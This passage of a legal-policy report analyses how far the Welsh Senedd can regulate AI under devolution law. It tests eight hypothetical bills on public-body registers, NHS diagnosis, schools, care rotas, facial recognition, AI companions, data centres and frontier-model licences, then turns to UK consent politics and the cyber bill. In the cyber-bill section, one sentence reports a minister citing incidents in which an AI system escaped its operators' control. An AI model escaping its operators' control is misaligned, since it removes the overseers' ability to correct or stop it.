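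The schedule also protects the general principles of criminal law. The Senedd cannot change the rules on who is capable of committing a crime, so it could not make an AI system criminally responsible for its own actions. Nor can it redefine recklessness for software developers. According to the guidance note, the Senedd can apply the existing types of sentence to its offences but cannot change which types are available. It could impose a fine, but could not create a new kind of sentence requiring a company to delete its model.

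These limits apply in addition to the reserved list. Even a minor offence is outside the legislature's competence if it relates to a reserved matter such as product safety.

#### Public bodies and protected Acts

A Welsh law generally needs a UK minister's consent if it gives a new function to a "reserved authority", which is a UK minister or department, or any other public body that is not a devolved Welsh one. The Senedd could require clinics to read the AI Security Institute's published results, but it would need consent to order the Institute to test breast-screening software. The UK Government has promised to answer requests for consent within 60 working days.

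A general Welsh rule does not need consent just because it covers a UK body. The guidance gives the example of a workplace smoking ban that applies to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, a UK body with offices in Swansea.

The schedule also prevents the Senedd from changing certain Acts, including the Human Rights Act 1998 and the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020, which deals with trade between the UK's nations.

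### Human rights and old contracts

A liability clause that passes the first four tests can still fail the fifth. All five judges agreed that the asbestos bill engaged the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions because it imposed new costs on employers and insurers for decades-old events and policies. That right protects companies as well as individuals.

A new liability does not always breach human rights, because the legislature may be able to justify it. An AI law that made suppliers pay for failures under future contracts would be easier to defend than one that changed contracts that clinics had already signed.

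### Who can refer a bill, and when

Checking begins before the Senedd debates a bill. The person in charge of the bill and the Presiding Officer, who chairs the Senedd, must each state whether they think it is within the Senedd's powers. The Wales Office asks UK departments for their views when the bill first appears and again after the Senedd passes it.

The Welsh Government's Counsel General or the UK Government's Attorney General can then refer the bill, or a single provision of it, to the Supreme Court within four weeks of the day the Senedd passes it. The bill cannot receive Royal Assent until the Court has dealt with the reference.

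A law officer can refer a bill without opposing it. The Assembly passed the asbestos bill, a private member's bill introduced by Mick Antoniw, on 20 November 2013. Huckle (2015), in *Referral of the Recovery of Medical Costs for Asbestos Diseases (Wales) Bill*, recalls announcing the reference as Counsel General three weeks later, although he believed the bill was within the Assembly's powers. The judgment came in February 2015, nearly fifteen months after the vote.

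Scotland's Lord Advocate referred the referendum bill to the Court even earlier, before it was introduced. A Scottish minister who introduces a bill must state that it is within the Scottish Parliament's powers. According to the Advocate General for Scotland (2022), the Lord Advocate did not have "the necessary degree of confidence" to advise that this bill was.

The Secretary of State for Wales can also block a bill within the same four weeks, even if it is within the Senedd's powers. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that the bill would harm a reserved matter or the operation of the law in England, or would conflict with international obligations, defence or national security. Either House of Parliament can annul the order blocking the bill. Senedd Research's *What powers does the Senedd have?* (2026) adds that the Secretary of State's decision can be challenged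 in court.

An AI company cannot refer a bill to the Court, although the Court may let it take part in a case, as it let the Association of British Insurers do in the Asbestos case. Once the bill becomes an Act, the company can challenge it, as Imperial Tobacco did. It could also wait to be prosecuted and then argue, as the two Scottish drivers did, that the legislature had no power to change the law.

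## Eight AI measures checked against the old and the new Welsh lists

If the Welsh Government drafted eight AI bills and asked its lawyers whether the Assembly could have passed each one in 2017 and whether the Senedd could pass it now, the lawyers could only predict the answers, because no court has ruled on a Welsh AI law. For 2017, they would consult the conferred list in Schedule 7, *Acts of the Assembly* (2006). For today, they would use the numbered paragraphs of Schedule 7A to the *Government of Wales Act 2006*. The bills considered here are all assumed to apply only in Wales and respect human rights, so the main question is what each one relates to.

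### A register of AI in public bodies

The first bill requires every Welsh public body to publish a list of the AI systems it uses. The body must also assess each new system for errors, discrimination and privacy risks before using it. A council that used software to decide which housing benefit claims to investigate would have to do both.

Under the old list, the Assembly could have passed most of this bill. The list's public administration heading covered the audit, regulation and inspection of public authorities, equal opportunities within them, and access to the information they held. However, the Assembly could not change the Data Protection Act 1998.

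The present list reserves equal opportunities (paragraph 187) and public access to information (171), but both reservations have exceptions for Welsh public bodies. The Senedd can add to what the Equality Act 2010 requires of these bodies, as long as it does not modify the Act. It can also make them publish information, unless a UK department supplied it in confidence. The bill is therefore probably within the Senedd's competence under both lists.

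The privacy assessment is the weakest part, because the reservation for personal data (170) has no exception. A court could find that the bill related to data protection if it set its own rules on what data a system may use. The drafters could instead make each body publish a summary of any privacy assessment that UK law already requires. They should also ask for a plain description of each system rather than the supplier's technical details, which may include trade secrets. The Wales Office's *Wales Bill Explanatory Notes* (2016), written for an early version of the bill that became the Wales Act 2017, treat trade secrets as part of the reservation for intellectual property.

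Paragraph 194 gives extra protection to laws about procurement and supervision. The Senedd can impose procurement duties on a devolved Welsh authority, or give an inspector powers over it, even if the authority has some reserved functions, as a council does when it handles housing benefit. The protection would cover a power to review all of a council's AI, but not a power over one reserved function alone, such as a power to review only its housing benefit software.

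The two lists do not apply to quite the same bodies. Under the Wales Act 2017, a devolved Welsh authority is usually one that works only in Wales and mainly on devolved matters, though universities based mainly in Wales also count. The old list was based partly on funding. It included public bodies that got at least half their money from the Welsh ministers, and statutory bodies that could issue a precept, a charge collected with council tax. Police and crime commissioners, who oversee police forces, can issue precepts, so the Assembly might have been able to put their AI on the register, but policing is now a reserved matter.

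### AI diagnosis in the NHS

The second bill lets a Welsh health board use AI to help diagnose patients only if a doctor checks every result, the patient knows about the software and the board publishes the software's error rate. Like the duty to test breast-screening software, the bill is probably a health law under either list. The old list conferred power over "Clinical governance and standards of health care", and the current one does not reserve health services.

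The doctor's check also involves the reservation in paragraph 140, which covers the regulation of health professions. These include the professions governed by eight named laws and "any other profession concerned with the physical or mental health of individuals". That phrase could cover a new profession, such as AI diagnostic technician, without an amendment. The old list had a similar exception for regulating health professionals.

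Hospitals decide every day which staff do which jobs, whereas professional regulation is mainly about who may practise and what happens to those who practise badly. An opponent could still say that the bill tells doctors how to practise. The drafters could make the distinction clearer by putting the duty on the health board and leaving the discipline of doctors to the General Medical Council, their UK regulator.

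The software's supplier has a better objection. If medical device law already allows a hospital to use the program without a doctor's check, a Welsh rule requiring one takes away much of the program's value, and the supplier could call the rule a second round of product approval.

The Wales Office described the product reservations as covering rules that suppliers must meet before putting a product on the market. A rule about how a hospital then uses the software is different. The drafters could emphasise this by letting each board drop the doctor's check once its own records showed the software missed no more cases than its doctors. The rule would then depend on the quality of care in that hospital rather than on a certificate for the whole of Wales.

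### Whether software is a product

Paragraph 79 reserves product safety and liability without defining a product, and UK law has no single rule on whether software is one. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets people sue over defective products, defines a product as goods or electricity and does not mention software. In a 1996 case about a council's faulty poll tax program, a Court of Appeal judge thought that a disk containing a program was goods but the program itself was not. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 puts "digital content" in its own category, alongside goods and services.

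Other laws do treat software as a product. Under the UK's medical device regulations, a program intended for diagnosis can be a medical device in its own right. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly includes software, though it does not apply in Wales. The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 is narrower. It defines a product as a tangible item, which seems to cover a scanner and the software inside it, but not software sold separately.

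None of these definitions controls the meaning of Schedule 7A, because Parliament wrote each one for a different purpose. A court would probably ask what the reservation is for. Common safety rules let a supplier sell the same thing throughout Britain. That reason applies to a diagnostic program as much as to a scanner, so the program is probably a product. A general chatbot used through a browser looks more like a service.

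Paragraph 73 also reserves the safety of services supplied to consumers, so the distinction hardly matters for them, but it is very important for a model that a company rents only to other businesses.

Whether a program is a product also matters more under the present list than under the old one. In 2017, showing that a program was not a product would only have removed one exception, and the Assembly would still have needed a conferred subject. Now it would leave the Senedd free to legislate unless another reservation applied.

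### Generative AI in schools

The third bill bans schools from letting pupils under 13 use chatbots for schoolwork, and from relying on AI alone to mark older pupils' coursework. Education was on the old list of conferred subjects and is not on the new list of reserved ones, so the bill is probably within competence under both.

A chatbot company could point out that its product is an internet service, which paragraph 84 reserves. It could also rely on paragraph 158, "Broadcasting and other media". The old list had an exception for broadcasting but not for other media, and the Wales Office thought the new entry covered all media content, including digital content. But if a court accepted so broad an argument, the Senedd also could not decide which videos teachers may show or ban phones in lessons. A court would more likely treat all of these as rules about teaching.

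The marking rule affects teachers' jobs as well as pupils' results. The Wales Bill of June 2016 would have reserved the professional duties and working time of teachers in state schools. The final list omits that entry but keeps the general reservation for employment (141). The marking bill would be safer if it regulated how schools must assess coursework rather than what a teacher's contract must contain.

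The bill would become much riskier if it made chatbot companies check the age of every user in Wales. A pupil who uses a chatbot for homework at home is using a consumer service that her school doesn't control. The drafters could instead forbid schools from setting work that requires a chatbot, or from accepting work that a younger pupil has done with one. For independent schools, they could make these rules a condition of registration.

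### Software that manages care workers

Suppose a home-care company's software books two half-hour visits back to back, although the carer needs twelve minutes to drive between them. Either the second client gets only eighteen minutes of care or the carer finishes late. The rota is bad for both clients and workers, so a law about it has two subjects.

The fourth bill forbids home-care companies from using a rota that no manager has checked, and from tracking workers' locations between visits. It would probably have been valid in 2017, because under the UK Supreme Court's judgment on farm wages, a law with a real connection to care could also be about employment.

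The Assembly used this freedom shortly before losing it. The *Trade Union (Wales) Act 2017* (vLex copy) stopped devolved public bodies from hiring agency workers to cover for striking staff. It received Royal Assent less than seven months before the new list took effect. Welsh regulations made the same year require home-care companies to show travel time separately from care time in their workers' schedules.

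Under the present list, the bill is probably outside competence. The employment reservation (paragraph 141) expressly covers the Working Time Regulations 1998, and paragraph 155 reserves health and safety at work.

The tracking clause may also fall under paragraph 38, "Use of surveillance systems". The preceding entry, on covert surveillance, covers only people exercising public functions. Paragraph 38 has no such limit, so it could apply to a private company's tracking app. But the Wales Office said this group of reservations concerned "some of the most intrusive activities which public authorities can undertake", which suggests a narrower reading.

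The Welsh Government's best defence would be that it wants better care and that any benefit to workers is a side effect. That is believable for the rotas, because rushed visits harm clients, but much less so for location tracking, which mainly affects workers' privacy and may even help a company notice that nobody has visited a client.

The drafters could drop the tracking clause and require care services, as a condition of registration, to meet a minimum visit length and allow enough travel time between visits. The rule would apply whether a person or a program wrote the rota. The drafters could also make managers answerable for unsafe rotas, using the exception in paragraph 140 that lets the Senedd regulate the social care profession. That exception does not override the employment reservation, so the redrafted bill would still carry some risk.

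### Live facial recognition by the police

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. South Wales Police was an early user, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used it unlawfully, partly because it had not done enough to check the software for racial and sex bias. The fifth bill bans Welsh police forces from using the technology at all.

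There is no realistic argument for the ban under the present list, because policing (41), the prevention and detection of crime (39) and the use of surveillance systems (38) are all reserved. A Welsh code of practice would not be much safer, because according to the Wales Office the surveillance reservations also cover safeguards, oversight and the choice of which public authorities may carry out surveillance.

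The old list did not include policing, either as a subject or as an exception. The Assembly could not have relied on the local government heading, because the list said that police and crime commissioners were not local authorities. But their power to issue precepts brought them under the public administration heading, which included equal opportunities. The Assembly could have tried a narrower bill that stopped commissioners from paying for facial recognition until someone had tested it for racial bias. Under the farm wages reasoning, the bill's connection with policing would not necessarily have put it outside the Assembly's powers.

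That argument probably would not have saved a complete ban. Chief constables, not commissioners, direct police operations. A power to regulate public bodies would also be very broad if it covered everything those bodies do. The ban was therefore probably outside competence in 2017 too, though a lawyer could have made a stronger case for it then.

No redraft would give the present Senedd control over police cameras. The Senedd could try to stop councils and health boards from buying live facial recognition for their own buildings, relying on the protection for procurement duties in paragraph 194, but someone could argue that a ban on buying a product is not a procurement duty. To regulate the police, the Senedd would need the policing powers it voted to seek on 1 December 2026.

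### AI companions for children

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. The sixth bill forbids companies from offering one to anyone under 18 in Wales.

The ban is probably outside competence under both lists. Under the old list, the Assembly had power over the "Protection and well-being of children", but the exceptions for consumer protection, product safety and internet services applied whatever heading a bill relied on. The present list has no general reservation for child welfare, but it reserves the sale of services to consumers (paragraph 72), the safety of those services (73) and internet services (84). Paragraph 56 could also apply to a companion inside a video game, because the Wales Office included age ratings for games in that reservation.

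The tobacco case is a serious counterargument. Scotland's ban on cigarette vending machines survived because its purpose was to reduce smoking, and Welsh ministers could argue they too wanted to reduce the use of something harmful.

Banning companions differs in two ways, though. Companions reach children through internet services, which have their own reservation. And ministers would be banning them because they thought the service was unsafe for children, a reason very close to the wording of paragraph 73, "Safety of, and liability for, services supplied to consumers".

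A milder bill that allowed companions if they passed a test for manipulative behaviour might do worse, because it would set a safety standard, which the Scottish tobacco law did not do. The tobacco case therefore gives ministers an awkward incentive to ban a product completely instead of making it safer.

A redraft could focus on settings where Wales is already responsible for children. It could require schools, children's homes and fostering services not to provide AI companions, and require social workers to ask about companions when they assess a child at risk. This would be much easier to defend as child protection, but it would do little about teenagers using companions alone on their own phones, who are probably the people ministers had in mind.

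### Planning limits on data centres

The seventh bill lets councils refuse permission for data centres that would use too much land, water or electricity. The old list conferred town and country planning. The current list reserves planning only for certain projects (184), such as large power stations and most overhead electric lines. It does not reserve planning for data centres. The bill is probably within competence under both lists.

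The electricity limit is the risky part because paragraph 96 reserves the generation, transmission, distribution and supply of electricity, and a rule that no data centre may draw more than 100 megawatts from the grid looks rather like a rule about supply. Paragraph 102 reserves energy conservation but lets the Senedd encourage efficiency "otherwise than by prohibition or regulation". The old list made the same distinction. So a compulsory efficiency standard for AI chips would probably fail, while a grant for efficient cooling would be much safer.

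Some data centres may have their own power stations. The Wales Office said the 2016 bill would devolve consent for generating stations of up to 350 megawatts. A developer could therefore seek permission in Wales for both a data centre and a 300-megawatt gas plant beside it. A 400-megawatt plant would need consent through the UK system.

Under Schedule 7B, a Welsh bill that relates to planning and not to telecommunications could still be invalid if it changed telecommunications law more than its planning policy needed. The Wales Office gave the example of a planning bill that amended the Communications Act 2003. The old schedule protected certain named laws but had no general protection for the law on reserved matters. A data-centre bill that rewrote telecoms companies' rights to lay cables would therefore face an obstacle now that it would not have faced in 2017.

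The drafters could tell councils to consider a data centre's effects on land, noise, rivers and the local grid, without setting a Wales-wide limit on power use. They could also encourage developers to send waste heat to nearby homes. Paragraph 101 lets the Senedd legislate on heat networks but reserves their regulation, so a scheme to help build a network would be safer than rules on how it must operate.

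It would make sense for the bill to cover all data centres, because cooling water has the same effect on a river whether the computers are training a chatbot or storing photographs. A rule aimed only at AI would need a separate reason.

### A licence for frontier models

The eighth bill makes it an offence to train or release a frontier model in Wales without a licence from the Welsh ministers. Neither list has an entry for this.

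In 2017 the Assembly would have needed a conferred subject to pass this bill. The closest subjects were the promotion of business and, under the education heading, "Promotion of advancement and application of knowledge". A law that stops people from building something until officials approve it does not obviously promote either, so the bill would almost certainly have been outside the Assembly's competence.

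The Senedd does not need a heading to legislate, but it must avoid the reservations, and the two halves of the bill differ here. It is doubtful that the Senedd could require a licence to release a model. Paragraph 79 applies if the model is a product, and paragraph 73 applies if it is a service for consumers. Companies would probably release it over the internet either way, so paragraph 84 would also apply.

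Training happens before release, inside a data centre. A company that trained a model near Newport and kept it for its own research would not be supplying a product or service to anyone. A licence for training therefore seems to avoid the reservations that cause problems for rules on release.

The health and safety reservation (155) creates a less obvious problem. The Wales Office explains that it covers risks that people's work creates for others who are not at work. That description fits an AI laboratory, because researchers are at work when they train a model and the licence would be meant to protect everyone else from it. A court might still think that Parliament was concerned with factories and chemical plants.

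The licence's purpose could also relate to national security (32) or the control of weapons of mass destruction (188). Leaving biological weapons out of the consultation paper would not help ministers much if the licence conditions were mainly tests of whether a model could help someone make one.

The bill would have a better chance if it covered only training and dealt with a wide range of harms. It would still be easy to avoid, because a company could use a data centre in Bristol. A more secure option would be to make safety tests a condition of Welsh Government grants or leases for AI data centres. Companies that didn't want a grant or lease could ignore the conditions, but ministers would rely on their control over public money and land instead of an untested power to prohibit research.

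### Where the two lists agree and differ

The change of model probably makes no difference for six of the eight bills. The four that would succeed under both lists concern public administration, hospitals, schools and planning, where Wales already makes most decisions. The bans on police facial recognition and AI companions would probably fail under both.

Only the frontier model licence benefits from the reserved-powers default, and only the part of it about training has a reasonable chance of falling within the Senedd's powers. The reservations for products, consumer services and safety at work cover much of what a general AI law would do, so the Senedd has much less power over new technologies than the default suggests.

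The care-workers bill has the opposite result because the old list did not mention employment and the new one reserves it. The same is true of policing, although the Assembly had a much weaker claim to it under the old list. The balance depends on which bills are chosen, and the conferred-powers model would look better for Wales if most of them dealt with AI at work.

Some paragraphs of Schedule 7A, including 194 and 198, override the reservations. Paragraph 194 protects procurement duties, and paragraph 198 allows the Senedd to impose duties concerning the Welsh language on anyone except a court, subject to the other limits on its Acts. The Senedd might therefore find it easier to require a chatbot company to offer its service in Welsh than to require it to make the service safe for Welsh children.

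| Bill | Old list, 2017 | Present list | Main obstacle now | Redraft with a better chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and assessment for public bodies | Probably within | Probably within | Personal data (170) | Publish existing privacy assessments instead of setting new data rules |
| AI diagnosis in the NHS | Probably within | Probably within | Product safety (79), health professions (140) | Put the duties on health boards and tie them to local results |
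| Generative AI in schools | Probably within | Probably within | Internet services (84) | Regulate schools, not chatbot companies |
| Software managing care workers | Probably within | Probably outside | Employment (141) | Set visit lengths and travel time as care standards |
| Ban on police facial recognition | Probably outside, with some argument for a narrower bill | Outside | Policing (41), surveillance systems (38) | Limit purchases by councils and health boards |
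| Ban on AI companions for children | Probably outside | Probably outside | Consumer services (72, 73), internet services (84) | Put duties on schools and children's services |
| Planning limits on data centres | Probably within | Probably within | Electricity (96), energy conservation (102) | Consider local effects without a fixed limit on power use |
| Licence for frontier models | Almost certainly outside | Arguable for training, doubtful for release | Safety at work (155), product safety (79) | Attach safety conditions to public grants and leases |

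## When both levels can legislate: consent, market rules and the UK record on AI

The Senedd could probably pass four of the eight Welsh bills without much trouble, but it might not have the final say. The UK Parliament could later legislate on the same subjects, and market rules could leave a valid Welsh law with almost no effect on products from England.

McHarg, in *The contested boundaries of devolved legislative competence*, explains that the limits on competence bind only the devolved institutions. Nobody can challenge an Act of the UK Parliament for dealing with a devolved matter, and no court can even rule on whether Parliament has crossed the boundary.

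Suppose the Senedd required a nurse to check every ranking made by a hospital's triage software, and a later UK government disliked the rule. The UK Parliament could repeal it. The Senedd could then pass it again, because hospitals would still be devolved and a Welsh Act can amend most UK Acts in devolved areas. The newest law would apply, whichever parliament had made it. In theory this could go on for years, but by political convention the UK Parliament usually would not repeal the rule in the first place.

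### The Sewel convention

The convention is named after Lord Sewel, the minister who described it in 1998 during a House of Lords debate on Scottish devolution. The Wales Act 2017 added it to the Welsh devolution statute, which now recognises that Parliament "will not normally legislate with regard to devolved matters without the consent" of the Senedd. The preceding subsection preserves Parliament's power to make laws for Wales.

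In the first *Miller* case, about leaving the EU, the UK Supreme Court considered almost identical words in Scotland's statute in January 2017. All eleven justices agreed that the words recognised a political convention and did not turn it into a rule that courts could enforce. The word "normally" would also be hard for a judge to apply, since it leaves the UK Government to decide when circumstances are abnormal.

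The procedure starts with a legislative consent memorandum, in which devolved ministers explain which parts of a UK bill need consent and whether they recommend giving it. The devolved legislature then votes. Governments also customarily seek consent when a bill changes the powers of devolved ministers, even if its subject is reserved. Much of the UK's recent technology legislation has needed consent for that reason.

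The devolved legislatures rarely refused consent before Brexit. The Scottish Parliament then refused consent to the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, and all three devolved legislatures refused it for the 2020 Act that implemented the withdrawal agreement. Scotland and Wales also refused consent to the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020. The UK Parliament passed all three Acts anyway.

These cases show that the convention fails when a UK government cares enough about a bill. They are poor evidence of how it works the rest of the time, because ministers often change a bill to avoid a refusal, and nobody counts the refusals avoided this way. McHarg thinks the convention restrained Parliament for most of the period since 1999 and encouraged governments to cooperate where their powers overlapped.

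For AI, the convention probably protects Wales best on subjects that matter little to Westminster. A UK government is unlikely to start a constitutional argument over how Welsh hospitals check their triage software, but it might start one over a Welsh licence for frontier models.

### Welsh standards and English products

The Internal Market Act can weaken a Welsh law without anyone repealing it. While the UK was in the EU, European law kept product rules in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland fairly similar. The UK Government wanted to protect trade between the four nations after Brexit, and the Act does this through two "market access principles".

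Under the mutual recognition principle, businesses that can lawfully sell a product in the part of the UK where it was made or first imported can also sell it in the other parts without meeting those parts' own product requirements. The non-discrimination principle covers rules about how businesses sell products, such as where a shop may display them. Such a rule applies to everyone unless it puts products from elsewhere in the UK at a disadvantage.

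A reading pen is a small scanner that reads printed words aloud. Suppose the Senedd required every AI reading pen sold in Wales to read Welsh as accurately as English, and a court accepted that this was a law about the Welsh language rather than consumer protection. If a firm in Leeds made a pen that read only English, shops in Wales could still sell it because English law allows its sale. A firm in Wrexham would have to meet the Welsh standard before selling its pens in Wales.

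The Welsh law would remain valid, but it would apply to few of the pens on sale. The Senedd's reasons for the law would make no difference, because mutual recognition has no general defence for rules that serve a good purpose. There is only a short list of exclusions, for things such as the spread of pests and diseases.

Other ways of writing the law would work better:

| Welsh rule about reading pens | Does it apply to the pen from Leeds? |
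|---|---|
| A pen must read Welsh accurately before anyone sells it | No |
| Shops must offer customers a demonstration in Welsh | Yes, unless the rule discriminates against pens from elsewhere |
| Schools may use only pens that read Welsh | Yes, because the rule controls use and not sale |

The demonstration rule could still be challenged. If it put pens from England at a disadvantage, the Welsh Government would have to show that it was necessary to protect life, health, public safety or security. Promoting a language is not one of the aims the Act accepts.

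The Act treats services differently. If the Leeds firm sold its reader as an online subscription, a court might well call it a service. For many services, a business officially permitted to operate in one part of the UK does not need permission again in another. But if England required no permission for online readers, Wales would have no permission to recognise, and a Welsh licensing scheme could apply to the Leeds firm. Whether software is a product already affects the Senedd's competence, and it may also affect whether a valid Welsh law applies to a firm from another part of the UK.

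There is a reasonable case for the Act, because it saves firms from having to build a separate Welsh version of everything they sell, and it does so without reserving whole subjects to Westminster. It also applies to rules made for England, but more than four-fifths of the UK's people live there, so most firms will design their products for English rules first. McHarg argues that the constraints introduced after Brexit restrict devolved decisions more than UK ones, and blur the boundaries of competence in a way that EU law did not. Parliament can also exempt its own laws from the Act at any time.

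UK ministers can add exclusions from the market rules after seeking the devolved governments' consent. They did this in 2022 for bans on certain single-use plastics. In 2023 the Scottish Government asked for an exclusion for its bottle deposit scheme, and UK ministers offered one that left out glass. Scotland then postponed the scheme. The Scottish Parliament had legislated for it years earlier, and businesses had already spent money preparing for it. A Welsh AI standard could run into the same problem. The market rules could also allow the gene-edited crops that England now permits to be sold in Wales.

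### The data bill and the meaning of "internet services"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a UK statute, relaxed the restrictions on important decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, while keeping safeguards such as the right to contest the result. It also required the UK Government to report on how developers use copyright works to train AI.

Neither government listed those parts as needing the Senedd's consent, because data protection and intellectual property are reserved. The two governments disagreed about other parts of the bill. The Welsh Government's *Legislative Consent Memorandum*, which ministers laid in January 2025, records how each government interpreted the same list of reserved matters.

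One disagreement concerned "smart data" schemes, which make companies share a customer's data with another business at the customer's request. A household might ask its energy supplier to send its usage records to a price comparison service. The UK Government thought the general powers to set up such schemes were reserved as consumer protection, but devolved where the customers were businesses. The Welsh Government thought the purpose of the powers was to help business and the economy, so no reservation applied even when the customer was a household.

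The other disagreement matters more for AI. Part of the bill set up a framework for digital verification services, which confirm people's identity online. The UK Government considered this part reserved because paragraph 84 of the Welsh list reserves "internet services". The Welsh Government called that "an extraordinarily wide interpretation". It pointed out that many public services use the internet, so the Senedd would struggle to legislate on most subjects if the reservation went that far.

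The same disagreement could arise over chatbots. Paragraph 84 could cover a good deal of AI regulation if the UK Government is right, but much less if the Welsh Government is. Welsh ministers argued that the clauses on public bodies' data helped companies to provide verification services and did not regulate how they did so. That argument would be harder to make for a Welsh law regulating how chatbot companies run their services.

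The governments did not have to settle the point, because both thought, for different reasons, that three of the verification clauses needed the Senedd's consent. Welsh ministers thought the clauses dealt with devolved matters. The UK Government thought two of them needed consent because they changed the functions of devolved Welsh bodies.

#### Why the Senedd agreed

The Senedd had already refused consent in May 2024 to an earlier version, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which contained many of the same provisions. A general election ended that bill before Parliament could pass it. The new bill no longer gave the Secretary of State one of the Welsh ministers' existing powers, over records of underground pipes and cables. That suggests the objections had some effect, although the UK had also changed governments in the meantime.

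Other objections remained over how the bill shared ministerial powers. *The Welsh Government's Legislative Consent Memorandum* (Welsh Parliament, 2025), a report by the Senedd's legislation committee, distinguishes several ways of sharing them. With a "concurrent" power, either UK or Welsh ministers can make rules for Wales. UK ministers should not normally do so without Welsh agreement, but they legally can. With a "concurrent plus" power, UK ministers legally need the Welsh ministers' consent. The bill gave the powers over smart data schemes to the Secretary of State and the Treasury alone, with no duty to consult the Welsh ministers.

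The Senedd nevertheless gave consent on 6 May 2025, by 39 votes to 11. By then the Welsh Government supported the bill, and the Welsh Parliament's *Legislative Consent* page lists a fifth memorandum on it. Cwmbran Life reported that Labour and the Conservatives voted in favour and Plaid Cymru against. Alun Davies, a Labour backbencher, complained that the bill failed a test the First Minister had set that morning, when she said there would be no consent to UK laws on devolved matters unless Welsh ministers had a right to consent. Rebecca Evans, the economy secretary, admitted that the governments were "not aligned in the devolution analysis", but thought UK-wide rules were important.

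The vote is therefore not evidence of who controls data or AI. The Senedd agreed to the bill without either government accepting the other's view of the boundary, and the vote would not bind a court if the question arose over a Welsh AI law.

The Northern Ireland Assembly was slower to decide on consent. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill (HL)* (2025), a UK minister said in a written answer on 5 June 2025 that it was still considering the question. The bill became law on 19 June.

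### AI companies and the cyber security bill

Parliament next tried to deal with AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK Government introduced in November 2025 to update 2018 rules on how essential services protect their computer systems. Those rules cover transport, energy, drinking water, health and parts of the digital economy. The bill adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate a company as a "critical supplier" if a failure in its systems could seriously disrupt an essential service.

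#### A reserved subject that devolved ministers help to run

In the Scottish Government's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), ministers accept that the bill is about national security and telecommunications, which are reserved matters. They still want the Scottish Parliament to vote on it because they are the cyber regulator for Scotland's health service and the bill would change their powers and duties. The Welsh ministers do the same job for health and drinking water in Wales.

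A devolved minister can therefore enforce a law that the devolved legislature could not have made. Suppose a Scottish hospital came to depend on a Californian company's triage model. If the company met the bill's conditions for a critical supplier, the Scottish ministers could designate it as one and fine it for breaking the security rules. The Scottish Parliament could not have created those powers if their purpose was telecommunications or national security.

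The governments disagreed about how much of the bill needed consent. The UK Government did not think consent was necessary for clause 15, which widens the range of incidents that organisations must report. The Scottish Government thought it was, because ministers would have to handle reports differently. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026) also treats clause 15 as needing consent. The department, which is Northern Ireland's cyber regulator, recommended consent to every clause on its list.

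The Scottish Government was more cautious. In January 2026 it declined, for the time being, to recommend consent to several clauses that would let the Secretary of State make regulations or set priorities for regulators. UK ministers could use some of these powers in devolved areas without asking their Scottish counterparts, and the Scottish Government wanted to know why UK ministers needed to be able to do this. Scotland and Northern Ireland considered the same powers, so their different recommendations probably reflect how much each government trusted UK ministers to use those powers carefully.

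#### The October 2026 clause

It was not clear whether the original Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill covered AI models. In the summer of 2026, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a digital service. According to the explanatory statement in the UK Parliament's amendment paper for the bill, they wanted to find out whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents.

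On 12 October the UK's AI minister announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the government was considering how the bill could deal with AI. His examples included reporting near misses and learning from incidents in which an AI system escaped its operators' control. He promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. He did not mention the devolved governments, although some of them regulate the hospitals and water companies concerned.

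The government tabled its amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow.

Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, gave a much broader account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith wrote that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and punish those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come under the bill. Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving very little time to examine it.

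The two accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers wide powers that they intend to use narrowly. But the width of the powers matters more for devolution than ministers' present intentions, because a later government could use the same clause differently.

The published consent papers all came too early to cover the AI clause. Scotland's memorandum dates from January 2026. A Senedd committee's report on the Welsh memorandum, titled *The Welsh Government's Legislative Consent Memorandum* (Welsh Parliament, 2026), followed in February, and Northern Ireland's memorandum in June. By the reasoning in the Scottish and Northern Irish papers, the clause would need consent if it gave new duties to devolved regulators, for example by making the Welsh ministers collect reports of AI incidents in hospitals. If it gave powers only to UK ministers, and only for national security or telecommunications,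 the UK Government could argue that consent was unnecessary.

If a bill left the details to regulations, the devolved legislatures would vote on the power before anyone had written the rules, because the Sewel convention applies to bills. When voting on a power to regulate "AI incidents", the Senedd would have little idea whether a future minister might use it to decide how Welsh hospitals run their software.

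The bill as a whole extends to England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, as the minister explains on TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) page. A new clause would normally have the same extent unless the bill said otherwise. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and six days later the Prime Minister was still promising to pass the bill.

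### No general AI law from Westminster

Apart from the cyber bill, the UK Government has preferred international agreement to legislation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what Andy Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November. He wanted countries to agree on four "guardrails", including human control of AI, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. He hoped to make them the basis of a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

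The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then ruled out a law on frontier models. He had already doubted that national legislation could slow the technology down. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds also argued Britain could lose access to the best models if it passed a law. Reynolds did not want to make testing before release a legal duty. Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed, and said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

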